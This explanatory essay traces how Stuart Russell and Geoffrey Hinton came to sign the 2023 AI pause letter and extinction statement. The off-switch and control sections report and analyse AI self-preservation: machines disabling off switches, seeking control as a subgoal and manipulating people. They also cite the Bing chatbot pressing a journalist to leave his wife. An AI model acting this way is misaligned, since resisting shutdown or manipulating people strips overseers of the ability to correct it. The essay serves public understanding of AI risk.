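# Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the AI risk letters of 2023

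## The two letters and the two scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are British-born computer scientists who have spent most of their careers in North America, Hinton chiefly at the University of Toronto and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2023 both warned publicly that artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm. In March, Russell signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but Hinton did not. In May, both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

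The March document, usually called the pause letter, is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers. The May document, the extinction statement, is the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI.

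| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Date | Dated 22 March 2023, released 29 March | 30 May 2023 |
| Request | A halt of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI become a global priority |
| Signatures | 31,810 by August 2026 | A list of names, without a total |
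| Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |

GPT-4, the benchmark in the pause letter, was then the newest large language model from the company OpenAI. Such a model is a kind of neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's output fits the examples. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text, mostly by predicting what comes next, and can then summarise documents, answer questions and write. In a CNN interview (2023) that appeared the day after the extinction statement, Russell said these models could bring general-purpose AI, meaning AI as capable as humans, one step closer.

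Superintelligence is a later stage of AI, much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. In the Future of Life Institute's website profile *Stuart Russell*, Russell describes the problem as "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves".

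### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting outside experts and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) names two of the experts, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network researcher at the University of Montreal. Everyone else first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. Russell also signed the letter, and its references include his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

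The letter opens with the complaint that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Four questions follow, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. Extinction was therefore at most one worry among several, and someone concerned mainly about disinformation could sign in good conscience.

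The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. Outsiders had to be able to verify the pause, and it had to cover all the key developers. The letter set conditions for resuming but no date. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers should build powerful systems only once they had good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and they would need more confidence for systems with greater potential effects.

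Those terms were demanding, because in 2023 nobody had an audit that could show that a large language model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. On a strict reading, the pause would have lasted until such an audit existed. The institute had more modest hopes. It wanted the companies to spend the pause working out together how to proceed more safely, and it expected the wider measures in the letter to take longer than six months.

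If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. This clause addresses the problem that a company loses by stopping voluntarily if its rivals carry on. The institute suspected that the leading developers would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and it argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The letter also lists other work for policymakers, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research.

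The halt would not have covered AI research in general or products already on the market, so much of the field could have carried on as before. The institute proposed total computation as a rough measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", so that a pause might apply to training runs above some threshold. It thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Its precedent for a pause was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA drew up rules for doing them safely.

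The letter's own page gives its date as 22 March 2023, but Russell gave the release date as 29 March in a Guardian article, which appeared on 2 April according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023). Press coverage supports Russell's date. Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, and another Fortune (2023) article the next day described it as published "yesterday". The gap is most likely due to an embargo, since the institute has acknowledged that the embargoed letter spread on social media before it was ready to publish widely. If so, 22 March is probably the date the institute put on the text while it was still gathering names in private, and 29 March is when the public got to see it.

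After the leak, pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, and the institute had to tighten its checks. Genuine signatures still came in quickly. Fortune counted more than 1,100 on the day of release, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the figure above 1,800 two days later. A copy that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023 has 27,565, about 87 per cent of the letter's total by August 2026. Russell comes second in that copy's selection of prominent signatories, after Bengio. Hinton, who still worked for Google when the letter came out, is not in it.

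### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement, by contrast, is 22 words long. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no deadline or policy and is addressed to nobody in particular.

The Center kept the statement to one short sentence because it believed that people who worried about the most severe risks of advanced AI found it hard to say so while so many other AI risks were under discussion. The Center also hoped to create common knowledge, which exists when people know something and also know that the others know it. A researcher who privately feared a catastrophe could see from the list of signatories that senior colleagues took the possibility seriously too, and so could a minister or a journalist.

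A statement with so little content can attract signatories who would never agree on a policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three laboratories that the pause letter had asked to stop work. The Center noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter in March.

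Such a broad sentence reveals very little about anyone who signed it. Two signatories could sincerely hold opposite views on how likely extinction is, how it would happen, and how soon. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further and called for an effort on the scale of the one that had reduced the risk of nuclear war, but the signatories had not signed his remarks.

Much the same is true of the pause letter, although it is long. The institute said that not all its signatories agreed with it completely. The letter does not argue at length that future systems would be dangerous, and relies on a list of books and papers to support that claim. A signature on either document shows only that a person agreed with the text. The two men's lectures, articles and interviews have to explain why Russell signed both documents and Hinton signed only one.

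### Geoffrey Hinton

The Center's press release put Hinton's name first. This made sense because the systems that worried the signatories were neural networks, and few people had done more to make them work.

Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology at King's College, Cambridge, in 1970 and then went to the University of Edinburgh for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. The prevailing approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules into a machine. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, favoured it, but Hinton preferred networks that learn from data. He found it hard to get funding in Britain, so he moved to the United States and worked at the University of California, San Diego, and at Carnegie Mellon University. He joined the University of Toronto in 1987 and has been affiliated with it ever since, except from 1998 to 2001, when he was the founding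 director of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London.

Hinton's best-known early paper, published with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986, popularised backpropagation. The method starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over many examples. Large language models still learn this way. Hinton did not invent the method and has credited Rumelhart with the basic idea. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it on neural networks in 1974. The German researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has complained that Hinton and others gave such predecessors too little credit. The dispute is about who came first, and has little effect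 on Hinton's reputation for keeping the approach going when most of the field had other interests.

That persistence succeeded in 2012, when AlexNet, a network he designed with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet competition in image recognition. The three had formed a small company, which Google bought for $44 million in March 2013. For the next ten years Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and worked on every version of GPT, which connects Hinton's laboratory fairly directly to the model named in the pause letter. Sutskever also signed the extinction statement.

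Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks. In 2023 the Center mentioned that prize and described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics came in 2024, too late to add weight to his signature, but it has since given him a much larger audience. He shared it with John Hopfield of Princeton, who had signed the pause letter. The prize recognised discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible, including the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the patterns typical of its examples. Hinton invented it with David Ackley and Terry Sejnowski in 1985.

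Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He signed the extinction statement that month as an emeritus professor. As of December 2026, he is still University Professor Emeritus at Toronto.

### Stuart Russell

Russell's authority comes instead from the breadth of his research, which covers most of AI, including probabilistic reasoning, planning and decision making, and from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. According to *Stuart Russell*, a biography from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, the book is used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries. Norvig also signed the extinction statement, so the Center could claim the support of both men who wrote the field's standard textbook.

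He studied physics at Wadham College, Oxford, graduating in 1982, and finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986. The SCAI's *Stuart RUSSELL* (2025) records that he then went to Berkeley, where he has stayed. He also worked with the United Nations on a seismic monitoring system for the treaty that bans nuclear tests, a project that has some bearing on the comparison with nuclear war.

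Russell had made the control of advanced AI his main subject long before the two letters. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how to build machines that remain beneficial to people however capable they become. He has also sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, so his signature on the institute's letter was unsurprising. Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award* (2025) reports a prize from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that honoured, among other things, "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety". The Royal Society elected him a fellow in the same year.

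The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) still described Russell on 26 November 2026 as a Berkeley professor and director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) names him president pro tempore of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a newer post. The association grew out of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CDAC Network, one of the association's affiliates, cooperation between governments lost momentum after the summit, and in May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell began work on a body that could speak for civil society. The association became a legal entity that November and had 136 affiliated organisations by January 2026.

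## Stuart Russell: from the Reith Lectures to both letters

In late 2021, more than a year before the pause letter, Russell gave British radio audiences most of the reasoning behind it as that year's BBC Reith Lecturer. He was the first computer scientist in the role, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The BBC has run the lectures almost every year since 1948, usually with one leading thinker giving the whole series. Russell's series, "Living with Artificial Intelligence", had four lectures, each given in a different city.

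| Lecture | Place | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Biggest Event in Human History | British Library, London | General-purpose AI would transform civilisation, and the usual way of building AI is unsafe |
| AI in Warfare | Whitworth Hall, Manchester | Governments should ban weapons that select and kill people without human supervision |
| AI in the Economy | University of Edinburgh | General-purpose AI would cut employment in virtually every sector |
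| AI: A Future for Humans | National Innovation Centre for Data, Newcastle | Machines should serve human preferences without assuming that they know them |

According to the BBC's programme notes for the London lecture, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, its title comes from a remark by Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. Russell also saw a possible golden age. The World Socialist Movement's summary of the series, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, quotes his hope that AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living.

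He did not think any of this was imminent. In a World Economic Forum interview from around the time of the lectures, he said that experts' median estimate for the arrival of general-purpose AI was about 2045 and that he was "a little more on the conservative side".

### Weapons and work

The Manchester lecture dealt with autonomous weapons, a danger that does not require superintelligence. Russell gives his full case in his article *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Russell compares this autonomy to that of a chess program, whose programmers wrote the code but do not choose the moves. He argues that all the component technologies existed by 2015.

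Russell's main objection to autonomous weapons is that one person can launch as many as they can afford, because nobody has to supervise each one. He imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a shipping container that holds a million of them. Such weapons would be cheap, and their owner could program them to kill only men of fighting age, for example, or one ethnic group. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would also let a war grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

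Campaigners had mostly warned that autonomous weapons would hit civilians by mistake, and Russell came to see this emphasis as a strategic error. He has a point, since better targeting would address their concern but make his worse. He does not oppose all military AI, and exempts human-piloted drones and missile defences.

Some listeners found the lecture one-sided. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Keith Scott of De Montfort University calculated that Russell had about 74 per cent of the airtime and complained that he ignored military uses that were more likely, such as supply and battle planning. Scott also called the threat "currently non-existent". That is hard to reconcile with a 2021 UN report, which Russell cites, that Turkish-made Kargu drones had autonomously hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. But the Kargu is the size of a dinner plate, and Russell admits that the swarm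 of a million is still speculation. In *AI in Warfare*, Day (2022) records a similar complaint from some members of a data ethics discussion group, who thought Russell had made the small, cheap killer robot sound like a product already on sale.

Russell learned from the campaign that a letter can do little by itself. In July 2015 he and other researchers launched an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which 4,667 AI researchers signed. Treaty talks were still at a standstill when he wrote his article, mainly because the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

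In Edinburgh he turned to jobs, which the pause letter would also raise. The BBC's *AI in the economy* presents the lecture as a choice between economists' optimistic forecasts of teamwork with machines and their pessimistic ones of mass exclusion from work. The optimists rely on a wealth effect. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people have more to spend, and their spending creates jobs elsewhere. Russell accepts the effect but thinks it depends on there being other jobs that machines cannot do. He told the World Economic Forum to imagine that everyone on Earth had a more cheerful twin willing to work for nothing, in which case hardly anyone would keep their job.

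Russell thinks the work left for people would be looking after one another, because a person knows from experience what grief or a hammered thumb feels like. Much of this work now pays badly. He contrasts a babysitter earning $5 an hour with an orthopaedic surgeon earning $5,000, and says the gap exists because we know much more about mending legs than about bringing up children. He wants a new science of improving other people's lives, which would take decades to build. The only near-term remedy he could offer his Edinburgh audience was redistribution.

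### The standard model and King Midas

The technical argument of the lectures is about what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which a designer gives the machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Route planners and chess programs work this way. Russell (2022) says in *If We Succeed* that the model has been increasingly successful but will become untenable in the real world, where nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

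One of Russell's Reith examples shows how an incomplete objective can go wrong. Suppose people ask a very capable machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalytic reaction that does this quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates over several hours. The machine worked correctly, but its objective did not mention oxygen, so it gave no weight to the loss. The designers could add a clause about oxygen, but then the reaction might poison the fish, and a further clause about fish would still leave out the seaweed. A human assistant would stop and ask, because people usually know they have not heard everything the other person cares about.

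Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A weak machine can do little towards a badly stated goal, and its owner has time to notice the mistake, but a stronger one finds more extreme methods and may finish before anyone can object. In a Future of Life Institute article on the problem, Russell stresses that the results may be irreversible.

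Russell thinks social media is already a mild case of this. Recommendation algorithms are designed to maximize clicks, and one way to get more clicks is to gradually change users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. He concedes that the evidence is thin. His own mathematical models produced the effect, but the companies withhold the data that could show whether it happens on their platforms.

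The obvious remedy, switching the machine off, may fail because a capable planner has a reason to keep itself running. Whatever its objective is, it cannot achieve it once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some people have replied that a machine would resist only if somebody had programmed it with an instinct for self-preservation, but Russell's argument requires only a fixed goal and enough ability to see that being switched off would prevent the machine from achieving it.

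### Assistance games and the off switch

In Newcastle, Russell presented the three principles behind his replacement for the standard model. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it treats human behaviour as the evidence about them. "Preferences" means a person's ranking of all possible futures, most of which nobody could write down. Put mathematically, the principles define an assistance game, a decision problem for a person and a machine in which only the person knows the goal and both work towards it.

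*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, reduced the idea to its simplest case. A robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot's evidence suggests that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

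| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask a person who is wrong with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

Asking a person who judges perfectly is worth twice as much as acting, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The gain of 4 equals the harm that the robot expects to avoid, 0.2 × 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that asking is strictly the best choice if the person is rational and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds however confident the robot is that the action is good.

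The person's mistakes reduce this advantage. Asking is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is greater than 4 only when *e* is below one third, so a robot that expects a higher error rate does better to act without asking. At *e* = ½ the person chooses at random, so asking is worth only 2 and being switched off gives the robot no information. The constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for asking.

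A robot that is instead certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − *e*) from asking. If the person judges perfectly, the two are equal and the robot gains nothing by asking. With any chance of error, it expects to lose by asking, so it has a reason to disable the switch. The person then can't correct the robot even if its certainty is mistaken, which is a small example of the standard model's flaw.

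A robot that is unsure about everything, however, will keep asking and do little useful work, and the authors found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. A machine also should not always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the requirement as a fine balance, in which the robot is uncertain enough to accept correction but certain enough to be useful.

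The game also assumes that the person knows enough to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and lets each side see only part of the situation. The robot may then have an incentive to disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational, because it may know something she does not. Simple attempts to restore the incentive to defer can backfire. This is a serious limit on Russell's proposal, because people supervising a machine more capable than themselves would not know everything it knows. Researchers have kept working on the framework, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the problem of safe shutdown as a special case of the assistance game.

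Russell also acknowledges that a machine could satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Designers cannot simply forbid all influence on preferences, since education changes them too. He has asked moral philosophers for help with this problem.

### Why he signed

Large language models fit this account less neatly, because they are trained to predict the next word and nobody gives them a goal like fixing the oceans. Russell explained his worry about them in a second World Economic Forum interview, recorded a few weeks after the pause letter and released in August 2023. People write to win an election or an argument, or to get a date. A system that learns to imitate their writing may acquire similar goals, because having those goals makes the imitation better.

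His example was a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, returning to the subject whenever Roose tried to change it. Russell acknowledged that there could be other explanations. If he is right, though, the makers of such a system are worse off than Midas, because they don't know what they have asked for.

This ignorance was one of his reasons for signing. He said companies were releasing systems to hundreds of millions of people when nobody understood how those systems worked internally. He was not very worried that GPT-4 would escape control, since it seemed poor at long-term planning. He saw misuse as a nearer danger, because someone could use it to write a million pieces of disinformation in a morning, each tailored to its reader. But many researchers were trying to add the abilities it lacked, and Russell thought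 it irresponsible to keep working towards general-purpose AI without knowing how to control it. He compared this to generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions because nobody had worked out containment.

The other reason was that governments were slow. Russell described the letter as a request for time for regulation to catch up with the technology. He spoke of pausing the "development and release" of more powerful models, which goes a little further than the letter's request to pause training. His Guardian article had the same emphasis. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, he argued there that governments must step in if the big technology companies refused to see the risks.

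Russell wanted regulation to put the burden of proof on developers. Passengers trust an aircraft because regulators control its design and the training of its pilots, and he saw no reason to treat AI more leniently. Developers often told him that it was very hard to stop their models misbehaving. He called that a lame excuse, one that nobody would accept from the operator of a nuclear plant that kept exploding. Under his proposal, a company that could not make its system follow the rules could not release it. He had no complete list of rules, but he wanted to start by banning machines from passing themselves off as human.

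Russell seems to have published no separate explanation when he signed the extinction statement in May, but his reasons probably had not changed in two months. He had already told the World Economic Forum that society could not risk a massive disaster with more powerful systems, "because once you lose control, you don't get it back". He had also rejected Yann LeCun's label for people who gave such warnings, "prophets of doom", saying that he was asking for work on containment, not predicting doom. By signing the extinction statement, he made much the same request in more general terms.

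### Objections to a pause

Critics of the pause letter doubted that anyone could enforce it. On the day the letter was released, Fortune quoted one critic as saying that a moratorium would be unrealistic without government involvement and "awful innovation policy" with it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

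Russell replied that people always call new technologies impossible to regulate and then regulate them. Like the Future of Life Institute, he cited the Asilomar conference, and he noted that the later ban on heritable changes to the human genome has largely held. He also thought regulation protects an industry from itself. By his account, the number of new nuclear plants fell by a factor of about ten after the Chernobyl disaster.

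These examples show that governments can set standards for a technology. They give less support for a sudden halt to training, because training happens inside private data centres and is harder to inspect than an aircraft. Russell's case for regulation is therefore stronger than his case for this pause.

Other critics thought a pause would mainly help OpenAI's competitors. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that the threshold was OpenAI's best model, so OpenAI would have to stop while others, including companies that employed some of the signatories, caught up. That describes the effect fairly, although rivals could only have matched OpenAI, since the pause would have stopped them at the same point.

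The international version of this objection is that China would carry on. Russell thought this was an illogical reason to do something dangerous, and he added that China had just announced stricter rules than the United States was ever likely to adopt. The rules required AI systems to output true information, which no language model can guarantee, and some people read them as a ban in practice. But the Chinese rules answer only part of the worry, because a rule about what a system may output to the public does not stop a laboratory from training a stronger one in private.

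Researchers whom the letter cited objected that it distracted from present harms. Its first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. All four issued a joint response on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the response, which the research institute DAIR published as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argue that the harms are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems, so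 regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

This is a better criticism of the letter than of Russell. In the interview where he defended the pause, he also discussed a chatbot that had invented a sexual harassment case against a real person. He wanted companies to pay penalties when systems they deploy give unlicensed medical advice. Bender and her colleagues could have supported most of that. They disagreed with him about whether machines might come to pursue goals of their own. If that is fantasy, discussing it takes time away from helping people whom AI is harming now. If Russell is right, rules for today's products will not be enough, because a company cannot be held to account for a system that nobody can stop.

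When the Forum's interviewer suggested to Russell that there had been no pause, he said the question was "up for debate". He mentioned the Chinese rules and a statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. Neither was the verifiable pause the letter had asked for. No laboratory appears to have paused in that sense in 2023, and no government imposed a moratorium.

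## Geoffrey Hinton: leaving Google and signing one letter

Hinton's warnings reached a wide audience while he still worked for Google. He gave an interview to the American programme CBS Mornings in late March 2023, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023). When the interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*). The Future of Life Institute released the pause letter on 29 March without his name.

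Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, while Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, dates the resignation to April. The New York Times broke the news on 1 May. Hinton told the Times that competition was pushing technology companies to release new systems dangerously fast, putting jobs at risk and spreading misinformation, according to The Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google*. He suggested comparing the AI of five years earlier with the AI of 2023 and projecting the difference forwards, a prospect he called "scary".

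The same day, Hinton denied on Twitter that he had left to criticise Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google".

Hinton gave a fuller explanation to the Spectator, whose reporter met him in London as the news broke. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) records three reasons. Hinton was 75 and found it harder to keep track of the fine details in technical work. He wanted to praise Google, and thought people would believe him more readily if he had left. He also thought anyone employed by an organisation censors themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say.

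Self-censorship as a Google employee was probably not the main reason Hinton did not sign a letter asking Google to stop work, because he kept rejecting a pause after he left the company.

Hinton's praise for Google also supports one of the pause letter's complaints. By his account, Google had chatbots for a long time and chose not to release them. Then OpenAI gave its technology to Microsoft, and Google had "no choice" but to compete. If so, a company that had wanted to be careful stopped being careful once it lost its lead, which is the kind of race the letter was meant to stop.

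In the first week of May, Hinton spoke to the BBC, the Guardian, Reuters and MIT Technology Review. On 25 May he gave a public lecture in Cambridge, "Two Paths to Intelligence", which the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Five days later the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement with his signature. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the Center had shown the text to Hinton and a few other well-known experts before it reached the AI laboratories.

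### Digital copies and brains

Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the computer models that imitated them. He changed his mind partly because of PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, and partly because of his last research project at Google, which he described to Joshua Rothman for a New Yorker profile that Scanlan later annotated.

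The project aimed to build hardware more like a brain. An ordinary digital computer stores a network's weights as numbers, so anyone with access can copy them to another machine. Hinton wanted chips that held the weights in the physical properties of their circuits. Such chips might run on 30 watts, about as much as a brain, while a digital system needs a megawatt. But no two chips would be exactly alike, so one chip's weights would be useless in another, and a chip's knowledge would be lost when it failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation".

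A new chip would have to learn by imitating the outputs of an old one. Hinton (2023) calls this "slow and painful" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the abstract for a lecture at MIT. People have the same difficulty, because a teacher cannot copy the connections in her brain into a pupil's. She talks instead, and the pupil's brain has to adjust its own connections until he can give similar answers.

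Digital copies of one model can share what they learn without talking. They start with the same weights, and each copy uses different data to calculate a change to every weight. All the copies then apply the average change. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies. If the first copy calculates an increase of 0.04 and the second a decrease of 0.02, the average change is +0.01, so both set the weight to 0.51. Doing this for every weight lets each copy benefit from data it has never processed. The method works because a given weight has the same function in both copies, whereas the connections in two people's brains don't match in this way.

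In BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton compares the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. He has also put numbers on the difference. A listener's notes on one of his lectures, titled *Hinton*, give his figure for speech as about 100 bits in a sentence. In a later interview, which CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. Dividing one by the other gives

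10¹² ÷ 10² = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion sentences. Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need nearly 1,600 years to say them all.

| Hinton's comparison | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | About 100 trillion | Up to about a trillion |
| Power | About 30 watts | About a megawatt |
| Sharing knowledge | About 100 bits in a sentence | About a trillion bits in one exchange |
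| When the hardware fails | The knowledge dies too | Another computer can run the stored weights |

This is the firmest part of his argument, because developers do train large models by dividing the data among many copies and combining what they learn. The ratio of ten billion is much less firm. A bit in a weight change is not a bit of useful knowledge, and many of the changes may be redundant or cancel out. A short sentence can also tell a listener a great deal, because it draws on what they already know. The sharing is also limited to training. The chatbots of 2023 did not update their weights while people talked to them, so what one copy picked up in a conversation did not automatically reach the others.

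Hinton also compared how efficiently brains and large language models learn. He told MIT Technology Review that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most a trillion, figures that also appear in Fortune (2023). Yet GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any one person. Even if it had known only as much as one person, it would have held a hundred times as much per connection. Hinton inferred that the model might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain. This was a reversal for him, because he had spent decades looking to the brain for ideas about learning.

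The inference is reasonable if efficiency means fitting a lot of knowledge into few connections. If it means learning from little experience, the brain was more efficient in 2023, because a large language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, pointed out to Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. Many of the brain's connections are also used for things that a test of general knowledge doesn't measure, such as sight and balance. So Hinton's numbers show that a digital system can gather more knowledge than any person, but not that it learns better in every way.

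Hinton disagrees with sceptics who call language models glorified autocomplete and doubt that they know anything. He argues that a system has to understand what somebody is saying to predict the next word really well, so training it to predict forces it to understand. He once tested ChatGPT with a joke of his own, "Fox News is an oxy moron". When he pointed out the space, it explained that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. "Forces" is a little strong, since a model can get many predictions right by matching familiar patterns, but it is hard to explain an unfamiliar pun that way.

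In May 2023 Hinton still thought people reasoned better than GPT-4. He expected machines to overtake them in perhaps twenty years, or perhaps five.

### Why a smarter machine might take control

Hinton also had to explain why a machine that knows a lot might be dangerous. He argued that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals because a system that can break a task into parts gets more done. Getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost every task. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, which will help him get whatever else he wants.

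Russell's argument about the off switch is a special case of this, but Russell proposed assistance games as a remedy. Hinton had no remedy in 2023, and told Rothman that the research question was how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control, and that "nobody knows the answer".

Hinton also did not think that a machine would need a body. He told an MIT Technology Review conference that it would have learned how to manipulate people from reading every novel and all of Machiavelli. Daniel quotes his conclusion that machines unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

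Hinton questioned whether people could stay in charge of something more intelligent than themselves. He knew of only one case where the less intelligent party is in control, a baby and its mother. Even there, he said, the mother cannot bear to hear the baby cry, and the gap in intelligence is smaller than the one he expected between people and machines. He also argued from evolution that if several advanced AI systems competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being nice to people might not help it do so.

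Hinton's argument about control is strong because, like Russell's, it assumes little more than a machine that can plan. The machine Hinton describes would seek control as a means to something else, so LeCun missed the point when he told Rothman that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence.

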